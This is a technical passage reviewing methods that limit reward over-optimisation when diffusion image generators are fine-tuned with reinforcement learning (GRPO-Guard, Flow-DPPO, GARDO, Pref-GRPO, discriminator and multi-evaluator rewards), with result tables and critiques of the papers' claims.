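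Averaging would also produce the lopsided clipping. With a range of 0.0001, an image passes the upper limit only if its summed log ratio exceeds 6.6. Whatever the value of $D$, that requires a random draw at least 3.6 standard deviations above average, which happens less than once in 6,000 draws. But once $D$ reaches 6.6, half the images fall below the lower limit. For a given shift in the mean, $D$ is largest where the noise is smallest, which fits the clipping at the final step. These calculations assume the update is independent of the noise in the image being scored, which is only approximately true when the algorithm reuses images.

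### GRPO-Guard's correction

GRPO-Guard adds $D$ back to the log ratio and multiplies the result by the step's noise:

$$\log\hat\rho=s\left(\log\rho+\frac{\|d\|^2}{2s^2}\right)=z\cdot d$$

The new quantity averages zero, and its spread depends on how far the mean has moved but not directly on the step's noise. In the earlier pixel example, the old mean was 0.34, the new mean 0.36, the standard deviation 0.22 and the sampled value 0.50. The log ratio was 0.062 and $D$ was 0.004. Adding them and multiplying by 0.22 gives 0.0145, which matches the sample's distance from the old mean (0.73 standard deviations) times the shift in the mean (0.02). The corrected value is no longer an importance ratio, but with ratios this close to 1, the correction should barely change the size of the update.

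The correction leaves each step's gradient proportional to $\Delta t$, so steps of different lengths still have unequal influence. Wang and colleagues therefore divide each step's loss by $\Delta t$. In ordinary Flow-GRPO, gradient size varied about 20-fold across denoising steps and was largest at the low-noise end. GRPO-Guard reduced the variation to about 2.5-fold.

The results use the composite held-out score described earlier, on which the untrained model scores 1.

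| Generator and reward | Proxy score, ordinary | Proxy score, GRPO-Guard | Composite, ordinary | Composite, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
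| FLUX.1-dev, text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The FLUX.1-dev runs used DanceGRPO, and the others used Flow-GRPO. The proxy scores in each row are nearly equal, so slower training alone does not explain the higher composite scores. GRPO-Guard also better preserved skills that the reward did not measure. After text training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.65 on GenEval with GRPO-Guard and 0.52 without it, compared with 0.63 before training.

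The correction may not account for all of the improvement, since other settings also changed. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GRPO-Guard used a learning rate of 0.0001 instead of 0.0003, and a clipping range of 0.000002 instead of 0.0001 for GenEval and text rendering. The clipping range had to change because the correction rescales the ratios, but the lower learning rate could reduce damage by itself. Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the correction separately on text rendering. Correcting the mean slowed the fall in the held-out score. Equalising the spread slowed it further, but also slightly slowed the rise in the proxy score. TempFlow-GRPO's weighting of the steps sped up learning but made over-optimisation begin much earlier.

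Neither the ordinary runs nor the GRPO-Guard runs used a KL penalty, so the experiments don't show whether adding GRPO-Guard to a penalty helps. On GenEval, the penalty seems to protect better than GRPO-Guard. ImageReward fell from 1.06 to 0.87 during training with GRPO-Guard, but rose from 0.87 to 1.03 in Liu and colleagues' run with the penalty. The two papers measured ImageReward on different prompts, but the scores moved in opposite directions even though both runs reached the same GenEval accuracy.

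### Flow-DPPO, a limit on the divergence itself

Flow-DPPO (Ping et al., June 2026) uses the divergence $D$, rather than the size of the ratio, to decide when an update has gone too far. The ratio depends on the random noise in one sample, so a ratio-based limit can treat two images differently even if the network's predictions have shifted equally for both. $D$ depends only on the two predicted means, which the algorithm has already computed.

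For each image and step, Flow-DPPO blocks the update if $D$ exceeds a threshold and the update would push the generator further from its earlier state. It treats an update as pushing further away when the image has a positive advantage and a ratio above 1, or a negative advantage and a ratio below 1. It allows all other updates, including those that move the generator back toward that state. When Ping and colleagues removed the direction check, training collapsed.

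The direction check still uses the ratio, so it can bring back some of the imbalance. With $D=6.6$, about 3.5% of ratios are above 1, so the rule would block almost every negative-advantage image but few positive ones. With $D=0.01$, about 47% are above 1, and the rule would block both kinds at nearly equal rates. This favours a tight threshold. In Ping and colleagues' tests, a threshold of $10^{-7}$ slowed early learning but ended slightly better than looser ones, and $10^{-5}$ made training less stable.

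Two generators were trained on several rewards at once, including GenEval-2. The table shows the runs that used Flow-GRPO's random sampler. Drift is the KL divergence from the original model, multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | SD 3.5 Medium: GenEval-2 | PickScore, new prompts | Drift | FLUX.2 klein 9B: GenEval-2 | PickScore, new prompts | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.4 | 19.99 | 0 | 25.4 | 20.05 | 0 |
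| Flow-GRPO | 39.9 | 22.07 | 3.81 | 46.8 | 22.62 | 0.79 |
| GRPO-Guard | 47.8 | 22.32 | 3.33 | 49.0 | 21.99 | 1.01 |
| Flow-DPPO | 48.1 | 22.58 | 2.49 | 57.7 | 22.90 | 0.49 |

Flow-DPPO had the highest scores and the least drift on both generators, though its GenEval-2 lead over GRPO-Guard on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was only 0.3 points. However, when training used the Flow-CPS sampler and GenEval-2 as the only reward, FLUX.2 drifted further under Flow-DPPO (0.68) than under ordinary clipping (0.24).

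The gain in PickScore is weak evidence against over-optimisation in these runs, because PickScore appears to have been one of the rewards. The new prompts test whether the gain transfers, but a generator that had learned to exploit PickScore could score well on them too. The single-reward runs are more informative. When Ping and colleagues trained only on GenEval-2, scores from other evaluators on the new prompts rose and then fell under every method, but fell less under Flow-DPPO.

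Flow-DPPO has a clearer advantage when the developer reuses images. On the first update after sampling, the old and new networks are identical, so neither clipping nor the divergence limit has any effect. Both matter more as the algorithm makes more updates from the same batch. When Ping and colleagues used each batch twice, Flow-GRPO and Flow-CPS levelled off or got worse, while Flow-DPPO kept improving. Reusing images with Flow-DPPO could save a lot of computation where sampling is computationally demanding.

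Ping and colleagues also prove that small divergences make improvement more reliable. Their bound is the algorithm's estimated improvement minus a penalty proportional to the square of the largest per-step divergence. But the theorem guarantees improvement only on the reward that the algorithm optimises, which may be a flawed proxy.

### GARDO's selective penalty

He and colleagues argue that a KL penalty on every image also holds back good ones, and that only images with misleading scores need restraint. To find them, GARDO compares how each image ranks on the proxy and on two other evaluators, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. With $w$ for the share of the batch that an image beats, its suspicion score is

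$$U(x)=w\big(\tilde R(x)\big)-\tfrac12\Big[w\big(\hat R_1(x)\big)+w\big(\hat R_2(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the other two evaluators. Suppose a boat with enormous letters beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% on aesthetics and 10% on ImageReward. Its suspicion score is 0.80. A boat with small, correct letters that beats 80%, 70% and 60% scores 0.15. GARDO applies the penalty, with $\beta=0.04$, to roughly the 10% of images with the highest suspicion scores. It raises or lowers that share slightly when average suspicion moves outside its range over the previous 20 epochs.

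GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 steps at most. This stops the penalty from growing until it blocks further learning. But because GARDO replaces the reference about 20 times or more in a 2,000-step run, the penalty only slows the generator's drift and doesn't limit its total distance from the original model. Preventing lasting damage then depends mainly on penalising the right images.

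The third part of GARDO rewards variety by multiplying each positive advantage by the image's DINOv3 distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. A good image therefore gets more credit the more it differs from its nearest neighbour. Negative advantages stay the same, so a poor image gains nothing from being unusual. He et al. describe this as amplifying the rewards of diverse images. Taken literally, though, the formula shrinks nearly every positive advantage, because the average distance between two images from the untrained model is only about 0.22 and nearest neighbours are closer still. Unless the code rescales the distances, low-scoring images gain more influence over the update.

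The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. PickScore and HPSv3 are better tests than ImageReward or the aesthetic score, because GARDO used the latter two to help select which images to penalise.

| Training | Steps | Proxy score | PickScore | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text, no penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
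| Text, penalty on all images | 600 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text, GARDO without variety term | 600 | 0.91 | 22.41 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| Text, GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| Text, GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 22.31 | 9.51 | 21.03 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 2,000 | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GenEval, penalty on all images | 2,000 | 0.81 | 22.5 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, GARDO without variety term | 2,000 | 0.95 | 22.1 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
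| GenEval, GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

After 600 steps of text training, GARDO had nearly matched the unpenalised run's accuracy and kept the other scores close to their starting values. In the GenEval runs, GARDO prevented most of the fall in HPSv3 but still finished below the untrained model, whereas the run with a penalty on every image finished above it. That run reached a GenEval score of only 0.81, so the table can't show which method would give better images at the same score.

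Besides preserving variety, the variety term raised HPSv3 from 8.61 to 9.27 in the GenEval run, which suggests that repetition and lower quality developed together. The table has no row that separates the selective penalty from the refreshed reference model, so their individual contributions are unclear.

GARDO's clearest benefit is in learning skills that the original model lacks. After training with GARDO on one to nine objects, the generator drew ten objects correctly in 38% of cases, compared with 28% without a penalty, 27% with a penalty of 0.01 and 9% with a penalty of 0.04. The strongest penalty held back learning by keeping the generator close to the original model, which could hardly ever draw ten objects.

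With DiffusionNFT, GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval in 400 steps and raised HPSv3 to 12.17. Variety still fell by a third, from 21.84 to 14.57, though it stayed above the unpenalised run's 11.78. A developer therefore cannot assume that the variety term will prevent collapse under every algorithm.

The selection method fails when all three evaluators make the same mistake. If the proxy and the other two all overrate vivid colour, a lurid image gets a low suspicion score and avoids the penalty. The other two should therefore give lower scores to images with the faults the proxy is likely to encourage. A developer can check this with the paired-image test described earlier.

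### Choosing a restraint

An ordinary KL penalty is the best starting point for a detector or text-reader reward. It is simple, and Liu and colleagues showed that it can preserve image quality while keeping final accuracy nearly the same. A developer can try two or three values of $\beta$ in short runs, then compare held-out scores and variety at the same proxy score. Early stopping adds almost no computation to any of these runs.

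If the penalised run learns too slowly because the original model almost entirely lacks the skill, GARDO's refreshed reference and selective penalty make sense, provided that suitable extra evaluators are available. The developer should still measure drift from the original model, because GARDO's penalty no longer does so once the reference is refreshed.

If sampling takes most of the compute and the algorithm reuses each batch, the developer should record how often updates reach each clipping limit. When the upper limit never takes effect, GRPO-Guard or Flow-DPPO is worth testing. Making fewer updates per batch is a simpler alternative, since frequent updates worsened over-optimisation in Zhang and colleagues' early experiments. GRPO-Guard and Flow-DPPO change how the algorithm limits each update, so a developer can combine either with a KL penalty, but the combination needs its own tuning.

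None of these methods can correct a flawed reward model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO-Guard cannot eliminate reward hacking caused by the reward model's own limitations. If the text reader scores enormous letters on a smeared hull above a well-drawn boat, a KL penalty makes such images less common and a limit on each update delays them. GARDO can discourage them if its other evaluators give them low scores. But the smeared hull still earns the higher reward, and reversing that ranking requires changing the reward.

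## Changing the reward so that it is harder to exploit

Developers can reverse a wrong ranking only by changing what the evaluator compares, the criteria it uses or the data it is trained on. Each change removes some errors but can introduce others, so a new reward needs the same tests as the old one.

### Win rates in place of scores

Choosing the better of two similar images may be easier for a VLM than giving each a well-calibrated score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, therefore have a VLM compare every pair of images in a group. An image's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins:

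$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf 1\{x^i\text{ preferred to }x^j\}$$

Flow-GRPO then normalises the win rates within the group, as it would normalise scores. For four pictures of a boat there are six comparisons, and the results might be:

| Image | Preferred to | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| B | C, D | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| C | D | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | None | 0.00 | −1.34 |

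Ordinary scores gave these same advantages in the earlier examples, whether the four rewards were 0.01 or 2 apart. Any group of four gets them if the comparisons are consistent and have no ties, however little the images differ.

Wang and colleagues blame reward hacking on the "illusory advantage" described earlier, in which normalisation magnifies trivial differences. They argue that win rates prevent it because they spread across the whole range from 0 to 1. But the normalisation divides by that spread, so a wider spread has no effect by itself. Win rates can even exaggerate trivial differences more than scores do, as in a group with one clear winner and three near-equals:

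| Score | Advantage from scores | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 1.73 | 1.34 |
| 3.02 | −0.57 | 0.45 |
| 3.01 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| 3.00 | −0.59 | −1.34 |

The three weaker images get almost the same advantage when it is computed from scores, but using win rates instead gives two of them advantages that are 1.79 apart, although their scores differ by 0.02.

Win rates limit the influence of outliers. In a group of eight, the largest possible advantage is 2.65 with scores and 1.53 with consistent win rates. If an evaluator greatly overrates one unusually dark image, using win rates reduces how strongly the update reinforces it.

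The harm from near-ties depends on how the VLM breaks them. If it chooses at random between images it can't tell apart, its errors mostly cancel over many groups. If it always picks the image with the same trivial feature, such as the sharper planking in the earlier example, its errors add up. Letting the VLM declare a tie would address this. Wang and colleagues compare whole training runs, so their results don't isolate the effect of near-tied groups.

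The Pref-GRPO paper trained FLUX.1-dev with several rewards and tested it on UniGenBench, the paper's own benchmark of 600 prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. One run used UnifiedReward's ordinary scores. Another converted those scores into win rates, which isolates the effect of ranking. The Pref-GRPO run used a different version of UnifiedReward that compares two images directly.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
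|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.81 | 64.85 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from those scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

A model trained with Pref-GRPO scored 5.84 points higher on UniGenBench than one trained on UnifiedReward's scores. Converting those scores to win rates accounts for 0.70 of those points, and the rest came with the switch to comparing images directly. Wang and colleagues still call the relative objective the key stabilising factor. Their best evidence is that the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style when they trained on the scores, and much less when they trained on the win rates.

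PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score are weak evidence that Pref-GRPO avoided over-optimisation, because all three also rose in the HPSv2 run, even though that run's images became oversaturated and its UniGenBench score fell.

Pairwise scoring of a group of $G$ images needs $G(G-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 28 for a group of eight and 276 for Flow-GRPO's usual 24. Scoring took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 with groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with groups of 16. The published request counts imply that the VLM judged each pair once. Some VLMs may favour whichever image comes first, and judging each pair in both orders to check for this would double the number of comparisons.

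Pref-GRPO is robust to random errors in its comparisons. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. This result doesn't apply to a VLM that consistently picks the darker of two images, because random reversals don't favour any kind of image.

Win rates also make over-optimisation harder to monitor. Without ties, the average win rate in every group is 0.5, so the training reward never rises and there is no proxy curve to plot against held-out scores. A developer can obtain one by regularly having the same VLM compare the current generator's images with the starting model's.

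### An evaluator for distorted images

Another approach is to keep the existing reward and add an evaluator for something it ignores. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong and colleagues found distorted objects under every reward they tried, so they built ArtifactReward to penalise them. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probabilities of the two possible answers:

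$$R_{\text{artifact}}=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

The VLM's weights stay fixed, and only the wording of the question changes. The developers started with about 200 labelled images, some clean and some flawed, and a short question about unrealistic artefacts. In each round, an automatic procedure collected images that the VLM had misjudged, analysed the errors and rewrote the question. It kept the versions for which the VLM assigned the highest probability to the correct labels. One resulting question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

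ArtifactReward ranked the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 test pairs described earlier, for an accuracy of 0.80 including ties. Hong and colleagues do not say whether they kept those pairs separate from the images used for tuning. If the "approximately 200 samples" are pairs, the two sets could even be the same, and 0.80 would then partly reflect performance on the tuning data.

The procedure adjusts only a question, which limits the possible bias. With 202 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy of 0.80 is about 0.028. If the procedure had picked the best of 100 equally good questions with independent errors, the chosen question's measured accuracy would be about 0.07 too high. Its true accuracy would then be about 0.73, which is still higher than ImageReward's 0.68, but no longer clearly higher.

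As separate evidence from training, the table shows WISE scores, judged by GPT-4o, for Janus-Pro trained with and without ArtifactReward as an additional reward.

| Generator and main reward | Realism without | Realism with | Aesthetic score without | Aesthetic score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.612 | 0.547 |
| 1B, Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.440 | 0.507 |
| 1B, ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.506 | 0.510 |
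| 1B, HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.596 | 0.521 |
| 7B, HPS | 0.475 | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.582 |

Realism rose in every pairing. For the larger generator, adding ArtifactReward more than offset the loss of realism that HPS alone caused. The aesthetic score fell when HPS was part of the reward but not when the small generator trained on the detector or ORM alone. Hong and colleagues attribute the fall to less exaggerated colour, an explanation that fits this pattern. All the benchmark judges are models, though, so GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL may judge realism by similar criteria.

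The new evaluator can also create new exploits. A generator could score well by producing nearly empty pictures, which have few places for an artefact, so ArtifactReward needs to be combined with a reward for content. Because ArtifactReward is instructed to ignore artistic styles, a generator could also learn to draw everything as an illustration, where a bent chair leg looks intentional.

### Combining several evaluators

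If evaluators make different mistakes, averaging their scores makes each mistake less influential. Suppose each of $K$ evaluators gives an image's true quality plus an error, all errors have variance 1, and any two errors correlate at $c$. The variance of the average error is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,c}{K}$$

Averaging four evaluators, each with an error variance of 1, reduces that variance to 0.25 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.85 if the errors correlate at 0.8. At that correlation, adding more similar evaluators cannot bring it below 0.8. If true quality also has variance 1, about half of an image's lead on a single evaluator reflects quality. Averaging four raises that share to 80% if the errors are independent, but only to 54% if they correlate at 0.8. Adding a detector or a text reader to PickScore should therefore help more than averaging it with HPSv2 and ImageReward, which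 probably share many of its errors.

Different evaluators also use different scales. For the earlier example of rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, HPS scored the flawed image 0.007 higher, while ArtifactReward scored the clean one 0.486 higher, so HPS would have little effect on a plain sum of the two. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 with Flow-GRPO on PickScore and text accuracy together, and the text reward apparently dominated. Text accuracy reached 0.91, but PickScore ended at 21.60, below the untrained model's 21.70. Training on PickScore alone raised it to 22.82.

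A developer can prevent this by normalising each evaluator's scores within the group before adding them. However, this gives every evaluator equal influence in every group, even when its scores show no meaningful difference between the images. Dividing each evaluator's scores by a fixed value, such as their typical spread within a group before training, avoids that problem. Adding scores can also reward an editor for doing nothing. In the editing experiments described earlier, an editor could earn half of the reward by returning the source image.

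### A separate target for each prompt

Ba and colleagues argue that weighted sums fail for a deeper reason. Each prompt has its own highest reachable score, and they illustrate this with the score distributions of 50 images for each of 20 prompts. A plain wooden boat might never score as high as a fireworks display, whatever the generator does. Many methods nevertheless minimise a loss of the form

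$$\mathcal L(x)=C-\sum_k w_kR^k(x)$$

with the same constant $C$ for every prompt. According to Ba and colleagues, pushing all images towards one global target leads the generator to take shortcuts on prompts that can't reach it.

As written, though, the constant has no effect on training, since it disappears when the loss is differentiated. The loss has no stopping point, so it keeps pushing the boat's score up after all the real improvements have been made and only exploits remain. Flow-GRPO has no stopping point either. It compares images only within a prompt, so a boat image never has to match the score of a fireworks image, but normalisation keeps the updates strong even when the group can't get any better.

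Their alternative gives each prompt its own target. Before training, the generator makes 50 images for a prompt, and several evaluators score them. The target is the Pareto frontier, the set of images for which no other image scores at least as well on every evaluator and better on at least one. Suppose three images score (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.6) on two evaluators. The third is not on the frontier because the second beats it on both. The first two are on the frontier because no other image beats either of them on both. Training pulls lower-scoring images towards the frontier by optimal transport, which matches one set of points to another at the smallest total distance.

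The first targets are images that the starting model has already made, and picking the best of 50 on a single evaluator corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 2.9, so the targets probably stay where the evaluators are reliable. Later, the method drops evaluators that have begun to fail and updates the frontier with new images, so this protection weakens. To choose which evaluators to drop, the method uses GPT-4o to check the images at intervals for early signs of collapse. GPT-4o's assessments agreed with those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples.

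Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo with DRaFT-K, a reward-gradient method, so their results may not carry over to Flow-GRPO. They count how often a trained model's image beats the untrained model's on several evaluators at once, which reveals trade-offs that an average can hide. Their model's image won on both ICT and HP, the two evaluators that agreed best with people, in 47.98% of cases. The best alternative, training on HP alone, is listed at 36.15%.

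The second figure conflicts with others in the same table. The HP-trained model beat the untrained one on ICT for 52.45% of images and on HP for 90.26%. These shares add up to 142.71%, so it must have won on both for at least 42.71% of images. Unless the treatment of ties explains the conflict, the Pareto-guided model's lead over HP alone is at most about 5 points, not 12. The HP-trained model also came closest to the Pareto-guided model in human judgements. People preferred the Pareto-guided model to the HP-trained one in 61% of comparisons, to the untrained one in 76%, and to one of the weighted sums in 80%. A developer with one clearly superior evaluator may therefore get much of the benefit by using it alone and stopping training in time.

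### Rewards learned from reference images

A discriminator is a network trained to tell reference images from generated ones. When it supplies the reward, images that resemble the references score higher. Mao and colleagues update the discriminator during training so that it can learn to penalise new exploits.

One version starts with PickScore and compares the average score of generated images with that of the reference images. If the generated images score higher, which is taken as a sign of reward hacking, the method retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image network to favour the references. Another version trains a small classifier on features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network whose weights stay fixed. The classifier scores both the whole image and randomly selected patches, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and gets ten updates for each update of the generator. A text reader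 has no weights to retrain in this way, so for text rendering the method adds CLIP similarity to a reference image instead.

Training with the adjusted PickScore gave almost the same score as ordinary Flow-GRPO (22.78 against 22.82), and text accuracy was 0.91 with both methods. People preferred the new method's images for quality in 70.0% of comparisons after PickScore training, and for aesthetics in 85.3% after text training. However, the changes reduced the damage without removing it. When Mao and colleagues compared these models with the untrained one, PickScore training still tended to reduce image quality, and text training slightly reduced aesthetic appeal.

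The DINOv2 reward did better. On aesthetics, people preferred images from the model trained with it to the untrained model's in 72.4% of comparisons, and the other two criteria also improved. Text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69 and GenEval from 0.61 to 0.69, although the classifier doesn't receive the prompt.

The size of the human study is uncertain, because the main text reports 12,000 judgements and the appendix 300. Some published win rates, such as 93.5%, don't correspond to a whole number of judgements out of 300, so the larger count is more likely unless ties were left out. The comparison with a KL penalty may also understate how well the penalty works. Flow-GRPO with the penalty reached a text accuracy of only 0.80 in the paper's tests, whereas Liu and colleagues reached 0.92 with it. Better tuning or longer training might have improved the lower result.

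Qwen-Image, a newer generator, made the reference images in these experiments, eight for each prompt. Some of the improvement may therefore come from imitating a better model, and the trained generator could inherit Qwen-Image's faults. Simply fine-tuning on the reference images was less effective, with a text accuracy of 0.68. People preferred the DINOv2-trained model to the fine-tuned one in more than 70% of comparisons.

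#### A reward with a natural stopping point

Beltran-Velez and colleagues use a discriminator differently. They train it once, to separate real images from the starting model's, and then keep it fixed. If $q(x)$ is the probability of an image in the real data and $p_{\text{base}}(x)$ its probability under the starting model, an ideal discriminator gives the reward

$$r(x)=\log\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}$$

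This reward is useful because training on it with a KL penalty and $\beta=1$ turns $p_{\text{base}}$ into $q$. By the earlier formula, training multiplies each image's original probability by $e^{r(x)}$. Suppose hands are well formed in 95% of real pictures but only 60% of generated ones. Well-formed hands get a reward of $\log(0.95/0.60)=0.46$, and malformed hands get $\log(0.05/0.40)=-2.08$. After training, the shares are $0.60\times e^{0.46}=95\%$ and $0.40\times e^{-2.08}=5\%$, the same as in the real data.

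A preference score has no such stopping point, since a more vivid picture can always score a little higher. Where there is a stopping point, it depends on the penalty. If the reward counted twice as much, 99.6% of the hands would be well formed, but the same effect on every feature would make the generator repeat whatever had been too rare. Flow-GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the weight of the reward from one prompt to the next, so its result would not match the real data exactly.

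In practice, a discriminator only approximates this ratio. If it worked on pixels, it might separate real from generated images by irrelevant artefacts, such as traces of file compression. Beltran-Velez and colleagues therefore restrict it to features from a frozen, pretrained vision network. In theory, training then makes the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that gives generated images the same distribution of features as real ones. It doesn't correct faults that these features don't represent.

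For SiT, one of the generators tested, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) fell from 9.38 to 2.62. FID compares the statistics of many generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. These results come from ImageNet generators and from adjoint matching, a reward-gradient method, so the same gains may not carry over to a text-to-image model trained with Flow-GRPO.

They also explain why a reward can teach something that ordinary training on the same data does not. Flow matching penalises errors in the velocity, but even a tiny error can make a hand look wrong. In one test, they used reinforcement learning to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward, then trained a second copy on the first copy's images in the ordinary way. The second copy's reward levelled off well below the first's.

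#### What a generator could exploit in a discriminator

A discriminator can base its reward on any difference between the reference images and the generated ones, including accidental differences. If every reference picture of a boat carries a photographer's watermark, the generator can raise its reward by drawing the watermark. With Flow-GRPO's usual sampler, the generated training images also contain leftover grain. The discriminator may learn to recognise this grain, and the generator may learn to hide it by over-smoothing its images. The images would then be too soft when users run a sampler that leaves no grain. Both sets should therefore have the same resolution, file format and processing, and the generated set should come from a grain-free sampler.

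A discriminator that doesn't receive the prompt gives a realistic photograph of a boat the highest score even if the prompt asked for a different boat. This matters most in long runs, where small losses in prompt following can add up. Giving the discriminator the prompt, or adding a separate evaluator of prompt following, would penalise such images.

A fixed discriminator is unreliable on kinds of images that neither of its training sets contained, so it has the same weakness as a preference model once the generator has moved far enough. Updating the discriminator helps only if the updates keep up with the generator. In their appendix, Mao and colleagues report that generated images scored above the references throughout training, which by their criterion is a possible sign of reward hacking. If the curves show scores from the updated evaluators, the updates never made the references score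 higher than the generated images, as intended.

### Scoring many images together

An evaluator that scores one image at a time can't reward variety. FID can detect a lack of variety, because it compares whole sets of images, but it gives no score to any single image. *AdaGen* (2026), which trains a policy for image synthesis, rejects FID as a reward partly for this reason. It instead scores each image with a discriminator that is updated together with the policy.

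Another option is to score a whole batch and divide the credit among its images. One simple rule gives each image the batch's score with it minus the score without it. Suppose a batch contains three identical images of a boat and one different boat image at a distance of 0.4 from the others, and the batch score is the average distance between pairs. Three of the six pairs have a distance of 0.4 and the rest have a distance of 0, so the score is 0.20. Removing the different image lowers the score to 0, so that image receives 0.20. Removing one of the identical images raises the score to 0.27, so each of those receives −0.07. Training would then make the repeated image less common.

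A model could exploit a reward for difference alone, because a smeared hull would also differ from the other three and earn the same 0.20. GARDO's variety term avoids this by rewarding difference only in images that already score well.

FID would be a poor choice for such small batches. It compares the averages and covariances of roughly two thousand features, and 24 images are far too few to estimate them. Even with enough images, a generator could match those statistics without making any single picture look right.

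### Larger and smoother evaluators

Making the evaluator larger should help if its mistakes come from limited capacity. RewardDance proposes scaling up visual rewards. Hong and colleagues group it with evaluators that, like ArtifactReward, derive a score from the probabilities a VLM assigns to particular answers. Such scores can vary continuously, but that doesn't guarantee finer distinctions, as ORM's many ties show.

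Making a reward model larger doesn't by itself correct errors that come from its training data. A larger model trained on the preferences of annotators who liked vivid colour may predict that taste more accurately and reward it more consistently. In the editing tests, Qwen3-VL's 32-billion-parameter version judged preservation no better than the 8-billion version. A developer should therefore run the paired-image test on a larger evaluator before paying for it.

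Smoothing addresses a different kind of error. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, described earlier, takes gradients from an evaluator flattened by small perturbations. A one-dimensional example shows what this can achieve. Suppose the evaluator has a false peak of height $h$ and width $w$, shaped like a Gaussian curve. Averaging the score over random shifts with standard deviation $s$ lowers the peak to

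$$h\,\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+s^2}}$$

If the shifts are three times as wide as the peak, the peak's height falls by 68%. In an image with thousands of dimensions, a peak that is narrow in many directions almost disappears. But a steady slope, such as a score that rises with colour saturation, stays the same because shifts up and down the slope cancel.

The published gains come from reward-gradient training. Flow-GRPO would probably gain less, because its random sampling already has a similar smoothing effect.

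### Generators that score themselves

Some recent generators use one network both to make images and to answer questions about them. Such a network can score its own images, so the developer doesn't need to train or run a separate model. It scores each image in its compressed internal form, without turning it into pixels. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) tested what happens when training relies on these scores.

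The main experiments used Scale-RAE, a generator that can judge its own images. The reward was the network's score for answering "yes" when asked whether an image matched its prompt. This reward can fail in two ways. The generator can exploit mistakes in its own judgement, as it would with any evaluator. It can also change that judgement, because the weights trained to generate images also produce the scores. Blocking the reward's gradient doesn't prevent the second failure, because updating the generator still changes the shared weights.

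To separate the two effects, Chen and Pan trained one set of generators with a frozen copy of the judge and another with the shared, changing judge, using five random seeds for each. They also measured how often each judge ranked good images above bad ones in a fixed test set, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Judge | Change in GenEval, points | Change in DPG-Bench, points | Ranking of the fixed images |
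|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | −7.6 | −3.0 | 0.812 throughout |
| Shared | −9.4 | −3.9 | 0.812 to 0.630 |

DPG-Bench is another test of how well images follow their prompts. In both the shared-weight and frozen-judge runs, the generators' own scores rose while the average of HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward fell. Most of the loss on the benchmarks occurred even with the frozen judge, so sharing weights worsened an already serious problem. The gap between the generators' own scores and the outside scores was larger in every shared run than in any frozen run, a result that would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time.

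The damage was hard to see in single images, and checking for smears or distortion would have missed it. The images remained coherent and varied, and the starting model would not have assigned them unusually low probabilities. But details no longer matched the prompts. A cat that should have looked out of a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van.

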